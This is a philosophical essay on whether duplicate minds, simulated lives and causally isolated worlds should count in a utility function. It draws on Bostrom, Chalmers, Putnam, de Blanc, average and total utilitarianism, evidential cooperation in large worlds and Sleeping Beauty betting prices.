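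Another reader gave the example of an AI that walks into a cinema, where an ordinary ticket costs 10 units of utility and the film is worth 100. For 1,000 units, the owner offers to copy the AI ten thousand times, show every copy the same film, and then merge the copies. If each copy's enjoyment counts separately, the offer yields 10,000 × 100 − 1,000 = 999,000 units, compared with 90 for an ordinary ticket. The reader thought that a sane AI would decline. He proposed that an agent should average the utility of its copies, which makes the offer worth 100 − 1,000, a loss of 900.

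His verdict is natural for an agent seeking pleasure for itself, since after the merger it will remember seeing one film. It is less persuasive from an impartial point of view if ten thousand viewers really enjoyed themselves. If the film were painful, averaging would count the suffering of ten thousand copies as no worse than the suffering of one.

Dai's supporting example was an AI that fills the universe with identical copies of one mind experiencing great pleasure. Few people find this future attractive. But it also lacks friendship, discovery and everything else that requires more than one kind of mind, so people may be objecting to the monotony rather than the duplication itself. Slightly changing each mind's favourite colour would make the copies distinct, but it wouldn't make the future much more appealing.

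That suggests a problem with small differences. If exact copies count once but any difference restores full value, 100 copies go from being worth 1 in total to 100 when somebody sneezes at a different moment in each. A reader of Dai's post suggested measuring how different two minds are and letting a near-copy's contribution grow with that difference up to a limit, beyond which every person counts equally. If each of the other 99 copies contributes 0.01, the total is 1.99.

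Without the limit, people with unusual minds would always matter more than people with common ones. Another reader found the limit ad hoc and was willing to accept that consequence. A defender of the limit can answer that we already treat ordinary people as fully separate however alike they are, and start to doubt this only when two of them are almost indistinguishable. Identical twins, for example, each have full moral standing. This answer describes our habits accurately, but we formed them in a world without copies.

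### A creator who could repeat a good universe

Philosophers of religion have reached the same question through the problem of evil, the puzzle of why a perfectly good and all-powerful creator would make a world with so much suffering. Donald Turner answers that such a creator would make every universe in which good outweighs evil, so ours exists alongside better ones. Klaas Kraay similarly argues that the creator would make all and only the universes worth creating and sustaining. Bradley Monton objects that, however many universes a creator made, he could have made more by duplicating some.

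Making our universe instead of a second copy of a better one counts against the creator's goodness only if duplicates add value. If a universe worth 100 points is worth another 100 when repeated, a creator who makes it once could have done better by making it twice, and better still by making it three times. If duplicates add nothing, he can stop after making one of each good universe. He then has a reason to make ours, which is good in its own way, but no reason to make a second copy of a better one.

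Someone who thinks duplicates do add value could suppose that the creator makes infinitely many copies of each universe, so that one more would not increase the total. This would raise the usual difficulties of comparing infinite worlds. Another reply uses the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things which share all their properties are the same thing. On this principle, two perfectly matching universes with no spatial relation to each other would be a single universe, so even an all-powerful creator could not make both. Dai's servers are in different places, so the principle gives no reason to count the people on them only once.

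### What LessWrong readers said

In a 2010 LessWrong poll, respondents said whether they would dig a trench with a pickaxe under a harsh taskmaster for a day, a month or a year in exchange for extra copies of themselves. The poll covered copies that stay in exact step with the original and copies that only face the same probabilities. *MWI, copies and probability* (Roko, 2010) gave no figures but reported an "overwhelming opinion" that neither kind was of much value.

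Commenters gave some of the reasons. One placed no value on copies that never diverge, because they would share one set of thoughts and emotions. Another would do a trivial amount of work for a first copy but expected rapidly diminishing returns from further copies. A third said he wanted his present memories and plans to lead to new and pleasant experiences, which a copy elsewhere could not do for him.

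This is informal evidence from readers of one forum, and the questions had faults. The poll offered no way to give a copy negative value. One person answered before noticing that the copies could not interact with him. Another complained that each copy came with a copy of the entire world, so a day's digging would have created billions of other people. The biggest fault was that the poll mainly asked people about copies of themselves. Roko invited altruists to substitute somebody they valued more, but a respondent who would not dig for his own copy might still dig to give a stranger a happy life.

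Roko thought that the respondents' indifference conflicted with their other attitudes. He imagined throwing a grenade with a quantum detonator at one of them, a commenter called Sly. The grenade has an even chance of killing Sly instantly, and otherwise Sly gets $100. If the many-worlds interpretation is true, Sly dies in half the branches and collects the money in the other half. Someone who puts no value on copies he cannot meet should be grateful for the $100 and want Roko to throw another grenade.

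Dai replied that many people seem to have three inconsistent intuitions. They value copies of themselves in other quantum branches, they do not value copies elsewhere in space, and they think both kinds deserve the same treatment. Another commenter pointed out that people would object just as strongly to a grenade with an ordinary random detonator, which creates no copies. The commenter argued that Sly cares about what may happen to him next and has no reason to care about unconnected copies. This explains Sly's reaction but does not settle what the copies are worth, because he would want to stay alive just as much if he valued them highly.

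A later commenter rejected the third intuition. He placed great value on new experiences, so he would not spend a cent on a copy living in step with him, but he held that repetition reduces value only among causally connected lives. He therefore counted the death of his double in another branch as a full loss, even if others like him survive. Under the same principle, somebody who discounts duplicates would not have to guess what unreachable servers are doing. But the principle brings causal contact back into an account of value that was supposed to ignore it. It is also hard to apply to Dai's 100 simulations, which exchange no signals but depend on one organisation's bank account.

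### How many copies one machine runs

All of these sums assume a definite number of copies. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* sets out what it calls the Ignore-Copies view, which holds that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. The discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?* asks whether two identical simulations of a person for 100 years are better than one. A respondent compared the second simulation to building the computer with transistors of twice the normal size, or running a single simulation at half speed for 200 years. Neither change seems to give the person more life, which is where the doubt about counting copies comes from.

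Bostrom uses a thought experiment to distinguish one bigger computer from two computers. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and begins with one made of copper wire. He imagines a plane running lengthwise through every wire and component, then slides a thin insulating sheet into that plane, and finally moves the two halves far apart. There is one stream of experience at the start, and Duplication implies that there are two at the end. The imaginary plane changes nothing physical, and the halves are already independent before they are moved apart, so the second stream must appear when the insulation goes in. Before that, current could flow around a blockage in one half by passing through the other. Afterwards, each half would respond separately if it received different inputs. By this standard, doubling the size of the transistors does not create a second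 stream of experience.

The insulation could also be added to one group of components at a time, in which case part of the experience may exist twice while the rest exists once. Unreliable components create a different kind of in-between case. Suppose that each logic gate in a computer gives the right output with some probability, and that on one run they all happen to do so. The run produces an experience if the gates are perfectly reliable, but Bostrom holds that if their outputs are pure chance, it only mimics the program and produces none. He finds it implausible that the experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. The experience also cannot become fainter, because no part of the run differs from any other in a way that would make red look pink or a sharp pain feel dull. He concludes that the amount of experience can be a fraction, such as 0.85 of a stream.

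A pain might therefore fall from 1 unit to 0.3 units and still feel exactly the same. Bostrom explains that there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people have it. Someone could instead say that it is indeterminate whether the unreliable machine runs the program. Bostrom replies that fractional numbers would then refine our original concept of a mind, so that it could apply to cases it was too imprecise to describe.

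The view that identical copies count only once has trouble with fractions of an experience. If v = 1 whenever any copy exists, even a fraction of one, then a machine that produces 0.01 of a happy experience is as good as one that produces the whole experience, and reducing a victim's pain from 1 unit to 0.01 achieves nothing. A rule on which v rises steadily with n and levels off at n = 1 avoids this, but under it the passer-by still has no reason to switch off 99 of the 100 torture boxes.

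The Ignore-Copies view also has a drawback in physics. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* argues that some of the most appealing ways to derive the Born rule in the many-worlds interpretation lose much of their support if the number of copies cannot matter. With Bostrom's fractions, the quantity of experience can be definite without being a whole number. But even a fraction of a copy requires the copper wire to run the program to some degree, and a sceptic can ask why the wire does so when an ordinary rock does not.

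## What makes a pattern exist

The sceptic's rock comes from an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1988. Roughly, a machine runs a program if its physical states follow one another in the way the program's states do. Putnam claimed that any ordinary object does this for any program, if we match up the states in the right way. If he was right, a rock on the computer owner's desk is already running the thousand happy lives, along with every wretched life anyone could program, so switching her computer on or off would make no difference to an existence-counter.

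### Reading a program into a rock

A traffic light is a machine that cycles through three states, from green to amber to red and back to green. To find this machine in a rock, we watch the rock for six minutes. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep altering it, so its complete physical state never repeats exactly. We can therefore give its state in each minute a separate name, from s₁ to s₆.

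| Time | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ |
| Lights | green | amber | red | green | amber | red |

Now let "green" mean "s₁ or s₄", "amber" mean "s₂ or s₅", and "red" mean "s₃ or s₆". Then the rock has gone through the same sequence as the lights, and other definitions would give other programs. Chalmers (1996) explains in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's recipe is meant to work for any machine that takes no input. A simulated city would need enormously long lists of rock states, but the rock would not run out of them because it enters a new state at every moment.

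John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, where he wrote that his wall was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the program's structure. He thought a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude such cases. His deeper objection was that physics alone doesn't make anything a computer, because people assign the ones and zeros.

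That would make the status of a sealed simulation puzzling, because nobody outside is interpreting the machine, and the inhabitants can't interpret it unless they already exist. Searle would not worry about the inhabitants, because he denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answers that running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:01, the traffic lights would still have turned from amber to red, but the rock would have warmed up and entered some state not on our list. Suppose the lights also have a fault setting that leads back to red. No fault occurred in those six minutes, so Putnam's recipe includes no state of the rock that corresponds to the fault setting.

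This requirement excludes less than it seems to. Chalmers shows that an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can count as running any machine without inputs. The clock provides a dependable sequence of states, and each dial setting provides another sequence for states that did not come up. A clock and dial are not enough for a machine with inputs, such as a button for pedestrians. But an object with a dial and a record of all its inputs can still count as running any machine with the same outward behaviour. For example, if such an object always prints zero, it would count as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then prints zero whatever the result.

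Chalmers therefore also requires the program's state to divide into components, such as individual neurons, that each correspond to a separate region of the physical object. The regions must affect one another as the program specifies, for every combination of states they could be in. A sealed simulation can meet these requirements without receiving any input.

Very few objects qualify as implementing something as complex as a mind. Chalmers could still construct machines that qualify wrongly, but they store the state of every part in every other part, so a machine with three parts triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. He thinks a better definition should exclude even these machines.

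The requirement may also be too strict. Many ordinary computers move data between memory locations, so a component of the simulated city may have no fixed location. Chalmers suggests relaxing the rule for such machines but doesn't settle how far it can be relaxed before the rock qualifies again. Shagrir argues that even good theories of implementation allow one system to run several complex programs at once, and so perhaps to have several minds, in which case the owner's machine might contain more than a thousand lives.

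Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) challenges the appeal to what would have happened. He argues that over a finite period every open system goes through the trace of a program, which is the sequence of states from one particular run. This is a weaker result than Putnam's, but if experience depends only on what actually happens, the trace may be enough, and the rock would again be a candidate for having experience.

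Chalmers mentions a related worry of Tim Maudlin's. Blocking a connection in a part of the system that is idle at the time changes what the system would have done in other circumstances, but not what it does. It is hard to believe that such a change could end an experience. Similarly, the owner could remove every circuit that her sealed simulation will never use. By Chalmers's criterion, she might end a thousand lives without altering any event in the run. That result is uncomfortable, but relying on the trace alone would imply that the rock contains the same thousand lives.

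### Hard cases for a sealed simulation

There are two alternatives to Chalmers's criterion. One, from the comments on jessicata's (2025) essay *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, limits how complicated the mapping may be. A short account of how a computer stores data is enough to match it to the simulated city, while matching the rock takes a list as long as the city's whole history.

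The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested a stricter criterion in a talk, *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* He proposed that a conscious thing must keep irreversibly turning microscopic fluctuations into large-scale records. It must also lack a "clean digital abstraction layer", meaning a copyable description that predicts its behaviour very well. An ordinary computer has such a layer, so the owner's simulation would contain no conscious beings. Aaronson was not convinced that his proposal is true, but he liked how many puzzles it would solve. He accepted that someone might have to look billions of years ahead to learn whether an event was really irreversible.

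| Case | Simple mapping | Chalmers | Aaronson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation running normally | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recording replayed | Yes | No | No |
| States worked out by hand | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lookup tables in place of people | Unclear | No | No |
| States scattered as "dust" | No | No | No |
| Encrypted simulation, key lost | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |

Suppose the machine records the complete state of the city at every step and later loads the recorded states in order. Each state is the same as in the original run, but it no longer produces the next one. Chalmers says a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence as he does without being a cognitive system.

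If a simple mapping is enough, and identical lives each count, an existence-counter should run the city once and then replay it as often as she can afford. A hundred replays would be worth 100,000 points. By Chalmers's criterion, the replays are worth nothing, and she should spend the money on another run. The bridge transform's test would probably count the recording, since its contents depend on the program's results. But a replay adds nothing, because the original run has already instantiated the program.

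A clerk could make a flipbook of the city by working out its states with a pencil, one to a page. Chalmers accepts that marks on paper can run a program, because a different mark on one page would lead the clerk to write something different on the next. Flipping through the finished book only replays a recording. An existence-counter who agrees with Chalmers should stop a clerk from calculating a torture victim's next second, but has no reason to stop anyone from flipping through the book afterwards.

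She would also have little reason to hire clerks to create happiness. Aaronson describes everyone on Earth simulating one brain's neurons by passing slips of paper, which would take several years for each second of thought. At three years per second, one hour of happiness would take 10,800 years.

Aaronson also imagines a lookup table, larger than the observable universe, that lists a brain's response to every possible sequence of stimuli. The owner could replace each inhabitant of her city with such a table, and the neighbours would notice no difference. If only behaviour matters, the replacement is harmless. Chalmers finds it troubling that an infinite table might be as conscious as a person, and his requirement about interacting parts excludes it. By that criterion, each replacement removes a life, and an existence-counter should not make it even if the tables use fewer resources.

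**Dust.** In Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*, a character runs a simulated copy of himself with the moments out of order, and the copy notices nothing unusual. He concludes that the moments of a life could be scattered through space and time like dust and still make up that life. *Dust*, an online critique, objects that a computer could not produce a later moment, complete with memories, without first calculating the moments in between. Egan agrees in *The Dust Theory* that skipping them is almost certainly impossible. But the objection applies to the novel's experiment and not to the theory, which does not require anyone to calculate the scattered states.

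Chalmers's criterion excludes dust because no scattered state causes the next. Egan replies that, in dust theory, causality is only correlation between states. He knows of no purely logical refutation of the theory, but he thinks the orderliness of our universe is strong evidence against it. If every arrangement of dust that contains observers were real, arrangements in which the observers are surrounded by chaos would outnumber those with uniform physical laws by billions to one. A defender of the theory could give simpler arrangements more weight, but would then have to justify the weights.

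If the scattered patterns of dust theory count, every life already exists, and an existence-counter has nothing left to do. Readers asked Egan why his characters should then pursue any goals, and he answered that human nature would keep some people going. This explains why they would act but doesn't give them a reason to. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *getting over dust theory* ignores scattered patterns because nobody can interact with them. An existence-counter can't use this argument, because it would then have to ignore the colonists on Yudkowsky's ship too.

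### A simulation whose key is lost

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with asking what would happen if somebody simulated a brain this way and hid the only key in another galaxy. To anyone here, the machine would seem to be turning random strings into other random strings.

In the 2025 essay, jessicata starts with the key beside the machine, so that the encryption is only an unusual way of storing data. Suppose a company encrypts its simulated workers, decrypts their finished work, and claims that nobody experienced doing it. This is hard to believe, especially if the work includes papers about consciousness. Next, jessicata moves the key away one centimetre at a time until it is a light year from the machine. It would be odd if one of those centimetres ended the workers' experience.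 Finally, somebody destroys the key, but an event a light year away could hardly end their experience either. jessicata concludes that the encrypted mind is probably still conscious.

Arguments by small steps can mislead. Removing a single grain never seems to destroy a heap of sand, but removing enough of them does. This argument is still fairly strong for anyone who accepts its starting point, because no distance from a key seems relevant to experience.

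A 2017 mailing-list post, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, asks how a mind simulated under encryption could have access to its own mental states without the key. It may not need the key, just as we don't need to know how our neurons encode a toothache to feel one. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) starts from a simplified version of the same technology and concludes instead that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular human being. Anyone who accepts this argument must doubt that simulations of people are conscious, whether or not they are encrypted.

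People who want to limit which mappings count also disagree about the lost key. A short mapping from the machine to the city still exists, because the key is tiny compared with the city's history, but finding it would take an impossibly long time. The inhabitants still exist if a short mapping only has to exist, but if somebody must be able to find it in a reasonable time, a torture victim among them stops existing when the last copy of the key burns. It is hard to see how burning a key could relieve anyone's pain, so an existence-counter should require only that the mapping exist.

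According to jessicata, the case also casts doubt on strict physicalism, because even someone who knew the machine's complete present state could not efficiently work out what the mind inside believes. Either reality has more computing power than physics does, or it contains more information, or some facts about minds go beyond what reality efficiently determines. But a physicalist can answer that facts may be fixed and still be hard to calculate, just as a large number has definite prime factors even if no computer can find them.

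Someone whose utility function counts whatever exists must still try to switch off a torture program after seeing somebody encrypt it. If she instead finds the encrypted machine with no records, she cannot tell whether it contains agony, bliss or a company's payroll. She would then have no idea whether to leave it running, even though its inhabitants might matter enormously.

### When "my world" needs a definition

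Own-world utility may not avoid these puzzles, because even an agent that knows which world it lives in can lose the concepts in which its goals were stated. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent's model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces that model with a quantum one in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states meet its goal.

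De Blanc proposes translating new states into old ones. U assigns utilities to states of the old model O₀, and φ maps states of the new model O₁ to states of O₀, so the agent can use U(φ(x)) as the utility of any new state x. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then learns it has five. A computer search for the best translation matched each end with the corresponding end, and split the new model's middle position about equally between the old model's two middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

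The search compares what the two models predict for every action the agent could take, so it uses something like Chalmers's counterfactual requirement. Without such a requirement, an agent could read its old goal into any new physics, as Putnam read traffic lights into a rock. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it becomes impractical for large models.

Suppose the computer's owner learns that she, the hospital and her whole city are simulated on a machine in a host universe. If "my physical world" means the host universe, the narrow reading excludes everything inside that machine, including the ten patients, so saving them is worth nothing. If it means the world she can see and touch, the patients count, but the people on her own computer still do not. She then needs to explain why being simulated disqualifies them but not her.

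If her world is the host's, the broad reading also changes to include every other simulation on the host's machines, most of which she will never hear about.

De Blanc's translation might preserve her concern for the patients even though they turned out to be made of data, since the simulated city has the structure that her old model described. But the same data might match her old model in a hundred places, and the method has no rule limiting her concern to one of them.

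Wei Dai argues that ordinary people already face a similar crisis. He imagines a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster gives it a model of the world that contains only particles. In their own models, people divide the world into themselves, other people and lifeless matter, and treat pain almost as a label attached to a person, but physics contains no such labels. Dai thinks we cope by keeping the old model and consulting physics when we need it, which lets us avoid deciding which movements of particles are pain. He doubts that this will work if people have many copies or merge into group minds. He also takes seriously the possibility that there is no principled way to translate our values into the terms of physics.

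### Whether vagueness defeats a value

Existence-counting utility needs a definition of when a physical process amounts to a conscious life. The broad reading of own-world utility needs the same definition, and if rocks run every program, a rock on one's own desk makes both views useless for the same reason. The narrow reading avoids this problem because it counts patients and ignores anything a rock might be simulating. But it needs a definition of a simulation, and both readings need a definition of where one's own world ends. The difficulty is therefore worse for own-world utility, although someone who is certain that she is not simulated, and who chooses only between ordinary patients, may never notice it.

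A vague definition still leaves many choices clear. Doctors disagree about the exact moment of death, but nobody concludes that killing is harmless. The owner's simulation is worth either nothing or 1,000 points, depending on which of the table's three criteria is used, while rescuing the patients is worth ten. Her choice between them therefore depends on how much weight she gives each criterion. Other choices do not depend on the weights, because no criterion makes a replay more valuable than a new run, or makes switching off a torture program worse than leaving it running when switching it off requires no sacrifice.

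Vagueness would defeat existence-counting only if there were no clear cases. There would be none if every mapping were as good as any other, because every object would then contain every life. Chalmers's criterion is unfinished, but it distinguishes a computer from a rock, so if he is broadly right, some cases are clear.

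## Whether isolated worlds change what one should do

Suppose the computer's owner believes that her machine would produce conscious lives and that a rock would not. She may still wonder whether she needs to think about lives beyond her reach. If including them in her utility function never changes which option is best, she can decide what to do without settling whether they belong in its domain.

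### When the isolated part cancels

Let W(a) be the value of the owner's own world if she performs act a, and D the value of everything isolated from it. If values add up and D is finite, the difference between two acts is

[W(a) + D] − [W(b) + D] = W(a) − W(b).

D cancels, as it did in the choice between the simulation and the hospital. The owner doesn't need to know whether the isolated worlds are happy or miserable, as long as her act neither affects them nor gives her evidence about them.

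This result holds only if values add up and D stays the same whatever she does. Philosophers discuss the first condition as "separability". Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, call a theory non-separable if which of two additions to a population is better can depend on facts about the people already in it. Full separability, with some other plausible assumptions, leads to a family of additive theories that includes total utilitarianism and critical-level utilitarianism, on which a new life improves things only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level. Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by welfare per person, is not in this family.

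### Averages that include strangers

Suppose the owner's world has 100 people, each with a welfare of 10, and an isolated region has 1,000 people, each with a welfare of 2. She can add ten people to her own world, each with a welfare of 5, without affecting anyone else.

| Average welfare | Own world only | Both regions |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 2.73 |
| After adding ten people at 5 | 9.55 | 2.75 |

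Somebody who averages welfare over her own world should not create the ten people, but somebody who averages over everyone should. A total utilitarian would create them in either case, because they add 50 points to both totals. The choice of domain therefore affects what an averager should do, even though nobody in the isolated region gains or loses anything. If the 1,000 people in that region had a welfare of 8, the overall average would start at 8.18 and the newcomers would lower it to 8.15. Somebody who averages over everyone therefore has to know how well off the unreachable people are before she can decide.

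Critics see this as a reason to reject averaging. Jeff McMahan raised the objection in 1981, and Derek Parfit gave it its usual form in 1984 with the example of ancient Egypt. Grill (2023) writes in *The Sum of Averages* that if the average covers everyone who ever lives, a discovery in Egyptology could reveal that a birth we thought was making things better is making them worse. Restricting the average to one's own world does not avoid the objection, because the ancient Egyptians lived in that world, as do the inhabitants of every distant galaxy by Lewis's definition.

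Grill wants to keep averages for future people, so he groups people by year of birth, takes the average lifetime welfare of each group, and adds the averages together. The welfare of ancient Egyptians then has no bearing on the value of a birth today. He grants that a more general worry survives, because his own life would still add less value the happier his contemporaries were. He finds that implausible for people who already exist, but less so for future people, whose lives he thinks may have value only collectively. If we set up a trust fund for somebody who will be born in 2207, and then learn that twice as many people will be alive that year as we expected, Grill doesn't find it implausible that the benefit to that person is worth half of what we first thought.

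Tarsney and colleagues reply that sharing a birth year is no better a reason for one life to affect the value of another. An ancient Mesoamerican woman deciding whether to have a child could never have heard of the Egyptians across the Atlantic, and people in galaxies too distant to signal within a lifetime are just as irrelevant to our decisions. Which distant births fall in the same year also depends on who is measuring, because according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of distant events.

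Adding up yearly averages can even favour a change that harms everybody. Suppose two people are born in one year with lifetime welfares of 21 and 31, and a third is born the next year with 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person with 21 is instead born a year later and everyone loses one point of welfare, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

Tarsney and colleagues don't think it is always absurd for a decision to depend on other people's welfare. Someone who objects to inequality within a community might think it wrong to create a child who would be much worse off than the neighbours. The neighbours seem relevant because the child would live among them. This suggests a principled reason to leave isolated lives out of an average, since nobody here has any ties with them. But ties do not sort people into separate groups. If Ann trades with Ben and Ben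 trades with Carla, Ann may have no ties with Carla, and it is unclear which of them belong in the same average.

Averagers can also reply that rival theories have problems. *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015) begins by observing that seemingly every theory of population ethics has unpalatable implications. Total utilitarianism implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population, however happy, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. An averager may decide that it is better to care about the Egyptians than to accept this conclusion. That comparison is fair, but it gives no independent reason to think that the welfare of unreachable people bears on whether to have a child.

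In a very large universe, an averager has less to find out than the example suggests. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if a large enough population is unaffected by our choices, average utilitarianism converges with critical-level utilitarianism in what it implies about them. Simple arithmetic shows why. If N people have an average welfare of m, adding n people with a welfare of w changes the average by

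n(w − m)/(N + n).

When N is enormous, N + n is practically the same for every option, so the averager in effect ranks options by n(w − m). The value m acts as the critical level, and it is the only thing she needs to know about the isolated population.

That fact can decide between the simulation and the hospital. The simulation adds 1,000 people with a welfare of one point each, so it scores 1,000(1 − m). The rescue gives ten existing people one extra point each, so it scores 10. The simulation is therefore better only if m is below 0.99. If m exceeds 1, running the simulation would be worse than leaving the computer idle. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for such results to matter in practice. But the owner cannot survey the unreachable galaxies, so she would have to base her choice on a guess about m.

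### Choices that go together

D might also differ between options, even for someone who adds values up. The owner cannot cause anything to happen in D, but D may contain people who think as she does and face similar choices. Her decision is then evidence about theirs. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect if one performs it, so it gives act a the score

W(a) + E[D | a],

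where the second term is the expected value of the isolated worlds given that she does a. It cancels only if both acts are equally good news about D. Updateless decision theory gives a similar result, because it treats her as choosing the output of every copy of her algorithm. Causal decision theory holds D fixed, so the isolated part cancels as before.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, explains the effect with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who reason alike each receive a letter and must answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other players $2, and answering D gives the sender $5. Each player therefore receives $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D. A causal decision theorist answers D, since it earns her $5 more whatever the others do. But if the others are almost certain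 to answer as she does, an evidential decision theorist answers C, because she can expect about $38 from C and about $5 from D. Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

The correlation need not be perfect. Suppose that each of two people can either keep a benefit worth k or give the other a benefit worth b. Let p be the probability that the other person gives if she gives, and q the probability that the other person gives if she keeps. Giving is better by evidential standards when pb > qb + k, that is, when

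b > k/(p − q).

If each person has an 80 per cent chance of matching the other's choice, b must be more than k/(0.8 − 0.2), or five thirds of k. If the chance is only 55 per cent, b must be more than ten times k.

Correlation with distant agents doesn't change what the owner should do if they all share her values and face exactly the same choice. If she has n perfect copies, all choosing between a simulation and a hospital, the simulation is worth 1,000(n + 1) and the hospital 10(n + 1), so the simulation still ranks higher. The ranking can change when the distant agents want different things, because she and they then have something to trade.

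Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or build a society full of art and science, which would be worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value them. A distant art lover lives in a world with plenty of art and a great deal of suffering, which she could relieve with little sacrifice of her own aims. If the two women reason alike, the first woman's building the society is evidence that the art lover is relieving suffering in her own world. Neither will ever learn of the other's help. Pretending to cooperate would be pointless, because people who reason the same way would also be pretending.

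The exchange depends on what each woman's utility function covers. In Hofstadter's game the player receives the money herself, but here the art lover relieves suffering in a world that the first woman will never see. If the first woman has own-world utility, she gives up a unit and gains nothing she values, however strong the correlation. A causal decision theorist whose utility function covers the distant world won't cooperate either, because she treats what happens there as settled. Only someone whose utility function covers the distant world and who follows a non-causal decision theory has a reason to take part. Under difference-only evaluation, the answer depends on whether "bringing about" an outcome includes choosing an act that is merely evidence for it.

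Oesterheld lists caring about distant regions as one of five conditions that a participant must meet. He expects that some agents will care almost exclusively about their own part of the multiverse, so benefiting them from another part would be very difficult or impossible. Not knowing about us is less of an obstacle. We can help people who have never heard of us, since doing so is evidence that others whom we cannot help are helping us.

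Oesterheld found very little discussion of whether people value what happens in other parts of the multiverse, so he turned to their behaviour on Earth. Most people in rich countries would rescue a child from a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and usually prefer local causes, even where the money would do more good abroad. He infers that most people are altruistic to some extent and care more about near events than distant ones. This is only indirect evidence about isolated worlds. A person may be willing to give up little even if she thinks a distant child's life is worth as much as a near one's. Cooperation also requires only some concern for distant places, so the two women in the example above could discount each other's worlds heavily and still both gain.

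Oesterheld claims that agents with different values can reason alike, so agreeing about decision theory does not make people agree about values. He illustrates this with a version of the game in which sadists win hours to torture somebody. If their choices are strongly correlated, each sadist does best by cooperating. This kind of cooperation can therefore serve terrible ends, since here it increases the total amount of torture.

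Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. The EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* lists two follow-ups from 2023: a formal model by Johannes Treutlein and a study by Lukas Finnveden of how the idea applies to AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* includes work from as late as 2025, but notes that the topic is not currently a research priority for the organisation.

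### What Sleeping Beauty should pay

A bet is the easiest way to measure the effect of concern for one's copies. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, she does not know which day it is. Philosophers disagree about whether she should then give heads a probability of one half ("halfers") or one third ("thirders"). In another version, a machine creates one woman after heads and two identical women in separate rooms after tails.

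Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, sets the probability question aside and asks what Sleeping Beauty should do. Each time she wakes, somebody offers her a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Identical women in identical situations will make the same choice, so after tails they buy either two coupons or none.

If she cares about the total winnings of all her copies, a policy of buying has an expected value of

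½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below two thirds of a pound. If she cares about the average winnings of the copies who exist, the expected value is

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x,

so she should pay no more than 50p. The first woman bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although they agree about the coin and about everything else in the experiment.

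Selfish women pay one of the same two prices, depending on what they mean by "me". Armstrong calls the two possible occupants Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Suppose Beauty identifies with her own body. There is a one-quarter chance that the coin lands heads and she is awake, in which case she loses x. There is another one-quarter chance that it lands heads and only Snow White is awake, which costs Beauty nothing. There is a one-half chance of tails, in which case she gains 1 − x. Her expected gain is ½ − 3x/4, so she pays up to two thirds of a pound. If she instead identifies with anyone who has her psychology, she counts Snow White's loss after heads as her own and pays only up to 50p.

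| What she cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Total winnings of all her copies | 67p |
| Average winnings of her copies | 50p |
| Only herself, identified by her body | 67p |
| Only herself, identified by her psychology | 50p |

The averager's price also depends on how many other people she includes. If she averages over her copies and k outsiders who have nothing to do with the bet, then from Armstrong's formula, the highest price she should pay is (2 + 2k)/(4 + 3k) pounds. This is 50p with no outsiders, about 57p with one, and about 65p with ten. As k grows, it approaches the total utilitarian's 67p. The outsiders could all live beyond the cosmological horizon, so this is a form of the Egyptology objection, except that only their number matters, not how happy they are.

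An observer could not work out Beauty's probabilities from her bets alone, even knowing that she wants to maximize the copies' total winnings. A causal decision theorist considers only the coupon in front of her, while an evidential one also counts the other copy's purchase. The causal thirder and the evidential halfer both pay up to 67p, and the causal halfer pays up to 50p. The evidential thirder pays up to 80p, because she gives tails a probability of two thirds and also counts two purchases after tails. She would buy at 75p, but on Sunday she would have expected that policy to lose her 12.5p on average.

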